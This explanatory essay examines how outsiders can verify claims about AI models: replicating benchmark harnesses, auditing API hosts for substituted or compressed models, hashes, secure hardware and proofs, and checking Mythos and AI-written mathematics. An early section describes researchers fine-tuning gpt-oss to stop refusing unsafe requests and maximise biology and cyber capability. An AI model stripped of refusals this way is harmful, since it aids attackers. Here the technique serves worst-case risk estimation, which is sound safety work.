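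A better objection is that further training takes specialists, data and computing power. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries were sometimes a better use of resources. Further training is worth doing when the answer depends on the most a model can do, as with dangerous capabilities, but the lawyer choosing between A and B doesn't need it.

### What further training revealed about gpt-oss

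OpenAI estimated the upper limit of one of its models' capabilities before releasing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had good training software and millions of dollars for computing.

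The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model could still do well on general tests such as GPQA. They then trained it further in each field, with a web browser and, for cybersecurity, a command line.

On one long-answer biology test, the original model scored zero because it refused every question. After the training, it scored above the researchers' estimate of expert performance. On simulated computer networks, the model also scored zero before the training, though not because it refused, and it still scored zero afterwards unless it received hints. Most of its failures on security tasks came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early, and practice in security didn't fix them.

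A score table would show zero for both tests. Someone with API access could read the replies and see that the model refused one test and failed the other, but couldn't learn how well it would have answered the refused questions. The further training showed how well it could answer them. It also made the failure on the simulated networks more informative, because the model still failed after practising on 264 security puzzles with OpenAI's most effective training methods.

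The study still doesn't establish the model's maximum capability. A determined attacker might do better, according to Wallace and colleagues, because the study's training data covered only some of the relevant skills, its tools were simple, and the researchers did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. Repeated attempts would also raise the score. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level security puzzles.

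In biology, the trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, though it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most tests. But the researchers didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training. The comparison therefore probably understates those models and overstates gpt-oss's lead over them, an error that did not favour releasing gpt-oss. Anyone with enough money and expertise could now correct the comparison by training the rivals as well. Only OpenAI could run the full version of this test on o3.

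### Weights without the developer's settings

OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss were not easy to reproduce, even with the weights published. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, at medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 72.1% without tools and 90.4% with them on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI didn't specify the tools, but Mavrin (2026) recovered them from the model itself in *In harmony with gpt-oss*.

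Mavrin ran gpt-oss-20b without telling it about any tools and recorded which ones it tried to use. When he asked it to list its tools, it named more than 170, most of them invented. He kept only those it tried to call, which included tools for searching files, opening them and editing code. He then built a harness with these tools. The harness used the message format from the model's training because the common interface converts messages to another format and may lose information.

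| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (%) | Mavrin (%) | Mavrin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4 | 91.7 | 87.5 to 95.0 |

The match is close, and Mavrin believed it was the first independent reproduction of these scores. It doesn't prove he found OpenAI's exact setup. At high effort, he let the model retry whenever it ran out of room for its text, and OpenAI may have handled this differently. The intervals also extend about four points on each side, so a real difference of two or three points could go unnoticed.

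If outsiders test a model with poor settings, its published score can look exaggerated. OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. In the leaderboard's logs, Mavrin found 860 attempts to use an editing tool that the harness didn't provide. He attributes the 36-point gap to the harness. That is plausible, but he reran only the smaller model.

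Bad settings can even reverse a ranking. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and reported 69% for the smaller one and 64% for the larger one. OpenAI's figures at high effort are 85.3% and 90.0%. The researchers treated their result as a surprising case of a larger model doing worse. I think a mismatch in the prompts, message format or scoring is a more likely cause than the weights, since OpenAI reports 85.9% for the larger model even at its lowest effort.

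An undisclosed harness makes a developer's tests harder to rerun, but skilled outsiders can often match the published scores anyway, even when the model is closed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a single harness, adjusted slightly for each model family, that matched or exceeded the developers' published scores for 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. The 61 included results for several closed GPT-5 models as well as gpt-oss. For average scores, the tester's skill may therefore matter more than access to the weights.

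Someone with the weights of gpt-oss can count its parameters and trace its calculations but, however skilled, can't list the texts it learned from or rule out that they included test questions. OpenAI disclosed that it had roughly halved the data from several biology sources, which an outsider could hardly have discovered from the weights. A few developers also publish their training data and code, for models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, so researchers can search those datasets directly for test questions.

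Hardware also limits what outsiders can check. OpenAI said that gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, but Mavrin points out that this is enough to load the model, not to run a long coding task. The computer also has to store intermediate results for the text so far, which may run to more than 128,000 tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, most outsiders have to rent machines or use a hosting company, and using a host brings back some of the uncertainty of a closed service. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

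### When is a closed model good enough for research?

Michaelov and colleagues' two main doubts about closed models are that versions change and that there is other software around the model. These doubts matter most to a scientist who wants a conclusion that will still hold next month. Their third doubt, which the camping example illustrates, is that some tests require information that closed models don't provide.

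Michaelov and colleagues illustrate instability with a test of whether a number is prime, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. A developer could solve this by offering fixed versions, keeping them available for long enough and giving credible assurances that it had done so, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that did all this. Verifying which model is answering is a separate problem for outsiders.

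They recommend that researchers use an open-weight model whenever possible and not choose a closed one for its reported performance alone. In their view, reviewers may reject a paper that draws conclusions from closed models without dealing with these problems. That standard is reasonable for a claim about how language models work, but it would be too strict for the lawyer, who can date her result, repeat the test before renewing her subscription and leave open why B did better.

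Michaelov and colleagues allow exceptions. One success by a closed model is enough to show that a system can do a task, even if nobody can reproduce the run later. A closed model can also produce a solution that people can verify without it, such as a mathematical proof. And researchers who study how chatbots affect the public should usually test the products people use, since a downloaded model would be a poor substitute.

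## How can an outsider know which model produced a score?

A score applies only to the version of a model that was tested, but an outsider who queries a service can choose a model only by name. Under that name, the provider may run older or newer weights, a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits and costs less to serve, or a router that sends some questions to another model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can have a harmless reason for switching models, such as moving requests to a less loaded variant when it is busy. Even then, the evaluator ends up with a score for a model they didn't mean to test.

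Such a switch is hard to notice from the score alone. Suppose the advertised model would score 85% on GPQA Diamond, a cheaper substitute would score 65%, and the provider sends a random 10% of the questions to the substitute. The expected score is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 65, or 83%. This two-point drop is smaller than the standard error of a single run on the benchmark's 198 questions.

### Ranking a service that has a fallback

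Providers disclose some of their routing, such as Claude Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 when a request is blocked. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used the API got a refusal instead unless they switched the fallback on.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the Intelligence Index, switched the fallback on. Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam but only 2% of those in GDPval-AA, a test of office work. The Decoder reported that the rate across the whole index was about 8%.

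In June 2026, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, objected to a ranking that listed services with fallback models alongside single open models. The reply was that the ranking measures services.

Ranking a model with its fallback on makes sense for a customer, who gets both. The ranking is weaker evidence that a closed model's weights are better than an open model's, because a second set of weights produced some of the answers. The Decoder gives Fable 5 a score of 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam with the fallback on, and the fallback, Opus 4.8, handled 9% of the tasks. From that score, an outsider can tell only that Fable 5 answered between about 49% of its own share correctly, if Opus 4.8 got all of its tasks right, and about 59%, if Opus 4.8 got them all wrong.

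The fallback to Opus 4.8 probably didn't make Fable 5 look more capable than it is, though. Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, so an unfiltered Fable 5 would most likely have scored higher on the blocked questions. The fallback recovers part of the points lost to the filters, while an open model running without filters loses no points this way.

Labels help readers tell the two kinds of entry apart. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed the top-ranked model as "Max, Default Fallback". A label doesn't show how much the fallback contributed, and the published rates use different measures. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens, while the 8% figure for Fable 5 is a share of tasks. The two can't be compared because a blocked question may have a much shorter or longer answer than the average one.

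### Comparing answers with a reference copy

When a provider doesn't disclose a switch, outsiders can look for it in the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this, which works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and had the model continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the service, and ten more from a reference copy, such as the published weights running on the tester's own machine. One answer isn't enough, because a model picks its words partly at random.
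3. Measure the distance between the two collections of answers.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

distance = w₁ + w₂ − 2b

To compute the distance, the tester counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The average count is w₁ for pairs of reference answers, w₂ for pairs of answers from the service, and b for pairs with one answer from each. If both collections come from the same model, answers match across the collections about as often as within them, so the distance is close to zero.

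Suppose the prompt is "The weather today is". The reference copy answers "cold and wet" and "cold and grey", while the service answers "warm but wet" and "warm but grey". The two answers in each collection match at two word positions, so w₁ and w₂ are both 2. Answers from different collections match at half a position on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2(0.5) = 3.

To see whether a distance of 3 is unusual, the tester repeatedly mixes the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the distance. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the real split gives the largest distance of the three. Chance would therefore produce a distance this large a third of the time, so the result is no evidence of a real difference. With 250 answers on each side, the random splits give a much clearer picture of the distances chance can produce.

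At that sample size, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text). It also usually detected a brief round of further training. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, the test nearly always detected the swap, though the rate was only about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

They then tested 31 commercial services that hosted four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. The answers of 11 services differed from those of Meta's published weights. The answers of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

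Different answers don't necessarily mean a worse model. On the coding test HumanEval, how much two services' answers differed explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. A host may also have changed the sampling settings without changing the weights. But the audit does show that 11 services did not reproduce Meta's model faithfully, so an evaluator who used one of them would have scored something else under the name Llama.

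### Compressed copies and mixed traffic

Cai and colleagues found that this test and several simpler ones miss substitutions that a provider might make to cut costs. The simplest check is to ask a model for its name, but a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often overrides the answer, and a model's answers rarely reveal whether its weights are compressed. A program trained to recognise models by their writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues had such programs separate original models from compressed copies, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

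The distance test did poorly on compression too. On smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy in fewer than 20% of trials, even when every answer came from that copy, so the 77.4% doesn't apply to every model and kind of compression. It worked better on larger models, but when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the test's false-alarm rate.

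An undetected compressed copy may not matter much to someone comparing capabilities, but compression isn't always harmless. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Compressing the 8B model, however, lowered its score on a mathematics test by about five points.

A provider can also cheat more directly by recognising questions from well-known benchmarks and sending only those to the advertised model. An outsider's benchmark score would then be correct for that model, but paying customers would get a cheaper one. Testing with private questions makes this kind of cheating harder.

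Newer tests need fewer answers from the service. For each prompt, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one answer from the service with answers from a reference copy of the model, typically 100, according to *DiFR* (2025). If the service runs the same model as the reference copy, its answer is equally likely to take any rank among the others. If the service's answers cluster at the top or bottom ranks, that suggests a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the same kind of distance as Gao and colleagues, but applies it to an agent's choice of tools instead of its wording.

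Even honest hosts run the same model differently, which complicates all these tests. They choose different temperatures, discourage repetition or add their own instructions, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that tolerates these differences and is designed to catch hosts that occasionally substitute another model. The tester runs each answer through the claimed model's weights and calculates how unlikely its words are under that model, compared with what the model would normally write. An honest change of settings shifts all the answers a little, so the test first fits one temperature to the whole batch to cancel the shift. It then counts the answers whose words are still too unlikely by more than three standard deviations. The test flags the service if the count exceeds roughly five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and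 the request settings.

Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 apparently honest services for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. It falsely flagged each service in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit takes 200 requests and a few minutes on a graphics processor, and costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

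| Substitute for 10% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another developer's model) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model of the same family) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The test did worst on the most ordinary case, a service that still gives some users the previous release. In the last row, the detection rate for long answers stayed at or below 7% even when a quarter of the answers came from the old model. *API-TAIL* counts moderate compression as legitimate, so the test isn't meant to catch it. A flag can also have an innocent cause. One host that openly adds its own instructions was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

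With the same tolerance for honest variation, the two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main short-answer comparisons. Mei and colleagues adapted those tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that some of the older tests' power came from treating every deviation from one standard setup as suspicious.

### A closed model has no reference copy

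All the audits of hosts described so far depend on open weights. The tester can run the published model, as LMArena did with Llama 4 Maverick, and so knows what its answers should look like. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model because only the developer has the reference copy.

An outsider can instead use the service's own past answers, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Suppose she saves 250 answers from closed model B in June and repeats the prompts in November. A large distance between the two sets of answers shows that the service changed, but not whether the developer replaced the weights, rewrote a hidden instruction or adjusted a filter. If the distance is small, the service probably stayed much the same, but the safety report may still describe a different version that the developer tested before June.

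An outsider can also compare answers from two companies that sell access to model B. If the answers differ, at least one company is serving something other than what the developer serves. This test also can't show which company's version, if either, matches the one in the report.

A developer could reduce this problem without releasing any weights by publishing several hundred answers from the version it tested, along with the prompts and settings. Customers could then use the distance test, which needs only answers, to check whether the service still produces similar ones. A dishonest provider could recognise the published prompts and answer them with the old version. The comparison would also fail if the developer had tested without the filters that customers get. It would still catch an unannounced update that the developer wasn't trying to hide.

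The probabilities a model assigns to words would give a stronger signal than its text, because they are more sensitive to small changes in the weights. But Cai and colleagues note that comparing probabilities also requires a reference copy of the model, and that almost no provider reveals the full probabilities.

### Hashes, secure hardware and proofs

Statistical tests give a probability that two models differ. If the developer cooperates, three other methods can tie a result to particular weights.

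A developer can publish a **hash** of its model's weights, a short string computed from the file. Changing even one number in the file changes the string, so publishing the hash commits the developer to one version. Anyone who later receives the file can compute its hash and compare the two, which takes little computation even for a large model. This lets people who download an open-weight model confirm that they have the right version. Customers of a closed model don't have the file, so the hash is useless to them until an inspector gains access to the weights or the developer combines the hash with one of the methods below.

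The developer can run the test in a trusted execution environment, an isolated zone in some processors that even the machine's owner can't alter unnoticed. The developer loads the weights and the test software into it, and the hardware signs a statement of what ran on which inputs. An outsider can then check the signature and the hashes. With suitable settings, the zone can also keep the inputs secret, so an evaluator could use private questions without showing them to the developer.

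Cai and colleagues tested the secure zone on Llama 3 8B with a single NVIDIA H100 chip. It reduced output by about 15% when the model handled one request at a time and by about 3% with 64 at once. That loss is small enough for a commercial service, but the figures may not hold for a model with a trillion parameters spread across many chips. The method also requires software that can be inspected and a provider willing to adopt it. Outsiders must still trust the chip maker, though they no longer have to trust the developer to name the right model.

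The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware.

Zero-knowledge proofs of which model produced a score require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million parameters. A language model makes a prediction for every token, and the leading ones are thousands of times larger. Researchers have since built proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large models as substantial. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that both secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs would probably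 have to become more efficient before companies could rely on them at scale. For a long agentic benchmark on a leading model, secure hardware is the more realistic choice.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | A file is the one the developer committed to | Which weights a service runs and how they score |
| Signed run in secure hardware | Identified weights and software produced a stated result, if the hardware is sound | Whether customers get the same weights, unless the service also runs in such hardware |
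| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights gave a stated output for a stated input | Whether answers without a proof came from the same weights |

None of these methods shows that a benchmark was fair. A developer could train a model on all 198 answers to GPQA Diamond, publish a hash of the weights and prove that they score 100%. It could also run ten versions and publish the proof for the best one, unless it had to name the version beforehand. If the signed or proven record leaves out the harness, it also won't show how many attempts the model had.

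### Compressed files of open-weight models

Even when a model's weights are open, an outsider can't always be sure which model produced a score, because many people who run a model at home download a compressed file made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights, not this file. A signature from the person who compressed it proves who published it, but not that it was made faithfully from the original.

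To check a compressed model, an outsider would compress the original again and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this is possible for Hugging Face's 200 most-downloaded collections of files in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 included all the information needed to repeat the compression. By contrast, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

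The count is zero partly because the format has no field for the compression program's settings. By a generous count, 148 of the 198 had their original weights and calibration data available and lacked only a record of those settings. A determined checker can also guess the settings. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four collections whose publisher discloses more than most. They could rebuild one file from the public descriptions alone. After they supplied two undisclosed settings, seven of the eight matched exactly on ordinary PC processors.

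One of the missing settings was the recipe. A file labelled as 4-bit may keep some parts of the model at higher precision, and the label doesn't show which. The other was whether the processor, when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounds after each operation or only once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 gives 0.0021 if rounded only at the end, but zero if the product is first rounded to 1.23. During compression, such tiny differences occasionally change the scale chosen for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

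Legitimate differences of this kind hardly affect capability. In the one model Liu and Tsai tested, the choice of rounding changed a standard measure of text prediction by 0.06%, which was indistinguishable from zero. But these differences make tampering harder to detect, because a mismatch between two copies no longer proves that someone deliberately altered one. In their tests, changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary variation, and their statistical detector missed a small, targeted edit altogether.

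For a capability comparison, an evaluator can avoid most of this trouble by publishing the hash of the file that produced the score. Others can then download that file and repeat the test, even if nobody can establish how it was made. The evaluator should report the score under the compressed file's name, because the original weights may score differently.

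## What can be checked when the public cannot use the model at all?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could neither download nor query. Anthropic called it a "step change" over Claude Opus 4.6 and gave access only to Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The companies would use it to find and patch security holes in important software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic worried about the damage the model could do and would not release it publicly until there were safeguards for its most dangerous capabilities.

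Anthropic published a system card, an announcement and a technical post by its security researchers. The system card ran to 245 pages, according to Rathod (2026), who summarised it on a personal blog. The table below lists some of the claims and what a reader could do to check them at the time. The scores come from Rathod and from DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

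| Claim about Mythos Preview | What an outsider could do in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scores 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified | Read the card |
| Scores 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6 | Rerun Opus 4.6, but not Mythos |
| Found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser | Count the flaws that Anthropic had described |
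| A flaw that Anthropic described in detail is real | Reproduce it on the affected software |
| Works with great autonomy | Read Anthropic's account |

Members of the consortium and a few evaluators, including the UK's AISI, could run Mythos themselves. Anyone else could rerun Opus 4.6 on CyberGym to check its score of 66.6%, but could not check Mythos's higher score, and so could not confirm the size of its lead.

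### Checking the output instead of the model

A programmer can confirm a software flaw without access to the model that found it. The programmer installs the affected version, runs the exploit and sees whether the program crashes or lets the attacker in, then repeats the test on the patched version, where the exploit should fail. Mythos's search for a flaw ended with a bug report that included a working exploit or steps to reproduce the problem, according to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026).

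A checkable output is a product of a model that anyone can verify without the model. One example is a flaw that others can reproduce. Another is a software fix, because anyone can run the program's tests before and after applying it. A mathematical proof is also checkable, especially if it is written in a language that a computer can check.

Outsiders could not check most of Mythos's discoveries this way in April, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, and describing the rest would have revealed them to attackers. Anthropic gave technical details for a subset that it chose itself.

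### What a published hash can show

For some of the undisclosed flaws and exploits, Anthropic published SHA-3 hashes and promised to replace them later with links to the documents. SHA-3 is a standard method of computing a hash from any file, whether it contains a bug report or model weights. Once the software maker has fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the report and anyone can check it against the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different report with the same hash, so a match means that this exact text existed when Anthropic published the hash.

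The text should include a long random string, because a short report would otherwise be easy to guess. If the report said only that line 214 of a certain file has a flaw, an attacker could hash that sentence with every possible line number until one hash matched.

A hash proves possession of a document, but the document could be wrong, so VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* goes a little too far in describing the hashes as proof that Anthropic possessed the findings. A hash also can't show whether a model or a person found the flaw. And a company could publish hashes of 200 speculative bug reports, wait to see which ten turn out to be correct, and reveal only those. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes and asking the company to reveal the document behind each one. Independent copies of the page, for example in a web archive, help confirm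 the date, which otherwise rests on the company's word.

### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

Publishing mathematics raises fewer security problems, so a developer can publish everything. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model that the public could not use. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

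Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the Lean kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. A careless translation of a problem that involves subtraction may therefore be much easier to prove than the original. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Epoch AI deals with this by settling the formal statement beforehand, then running a checker called Comparator that accepts only submissions that prove that exact statement from permitted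 axioms.

The Lean proof and the paper can also differ. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but no computer has checked the argument in the paper.

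Human readers have to check the results that lack Lean proofs. On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it discovered the issues in an internal audit.

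Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this doesn't measure the error rate, because mathematicians can't have reviewed most of them in a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Poor writing slows the review. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

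Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* states that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI's announcement fits the second report better, because it mentions the group's advice on how to release results but no review of the proofs.

Epoch AI keeps a list of 68 difficult problems that were open in August 2026. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, and Epoch credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release. Later work has had more checking by machine. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a 47-year-old conjecture in the theory of computation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently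 written proof checkers, but that no full review by mathematicians is publicly documented.

OpenAI has also announced a result without publishing the output. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is published, outsiders cannot check the claim, just as they cannot check Mythos's benchmark scores.

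### A 1% success rate and 300 attempts

A correct proof establishes that the system which produced it, including any human help, could produce it at least once. It says very little about how often. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A model that succeeds half the time reaches 97% in only five attempts. Both developers could then publish one correct proof, and a reader who saw only the proofs could not tell which model succeeds more often. A customer would notice quickly, because the weaker model fails 99 times out of 100.

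OpenAI released more information than this in October. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups of results represents one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. This figure is rough because some results are only partial, a group may cover several problems, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed on. This would help with comparisons, because anyone could try the same problems on a model they have access to.

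The amount of computing power used is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI says the average result took about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If that figure covers only the successes, and each of the 4,000 attempts took just as long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. When OpenAI published an earlier set of ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

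Human help is even harder to see in a finished proof. According to Engadget, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said of the August set that its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, while the model had generated the mathematical arguments. OpenAI's statement is the only evidence readers have for this division of labour.

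After the Navier–Stokes result, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The Lean proof can't settle the dispute, because it would be equally valid whether or not the allegation is true.

A correct answer may also have been published before. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. The solutions were real, so catching the mistake required knowing the literature, not just checking the mathematics.

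### FrontierMath Erdős: counting the failures

Bloom later helped build a test that records failures along with successes. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier demonstrations of AI solving open problems "fall short of a systematic study". Bloom chose the 68 problems on Epoch's list for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a Lean proof or disproof that passes Comparator. It has no internet access, only an offline collection of papers and some mathematical software.

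In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI reports testing five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. This difference is weak evidence for ranking the models. If Astra and Sol were equally able, and two problems were each solved by only one of them, Astra would have solved both by chance a quarter of the time.

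Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | – |

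Altogether, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%, but its success rate varied by problem. It solved two of them every time and most of them never, so the 1% example is simplified in treating attempts as independent. The only way to learn whether a model's successes are spread across problems or concentrated in a few is to run it repeatedly on the same problem, and outsiders can't do that with an unreleased model.

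Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. A press release about a single success could truthfully give the cost as $47 and leave out the total.

A low score on this test may understate a model's mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. An OpenAI model's proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

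Epoch's count of 17 problems solved by late October includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. OpenAI's unreleased model has no score under Epoch's rules, so comparing the 17 with Astra's two problems doesn't show that the unreleased model is several times better.

A developer can supply a comparable record without releasing the model. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems written by outside mathematicians. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had run an internal model on all ten, and it published the attempts. Because OpenAI did not choose the problems, readers could count the failures as well as the successes.

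### Small open models and the showcased Mythos bugs

Outsiders who can't run a closed model can still test whether models they can run reproduce its published successes. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, an AI security company, did this with flaws that Anthropic had showcased for Mythos. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that his team gave small, cheap open-weight models the relevant code, and that the models recovered much of the same analysis. He concludes that the advantage lies in the system around a model, into which experts build their knowledge, rather than in the model itself. AISLE sells such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

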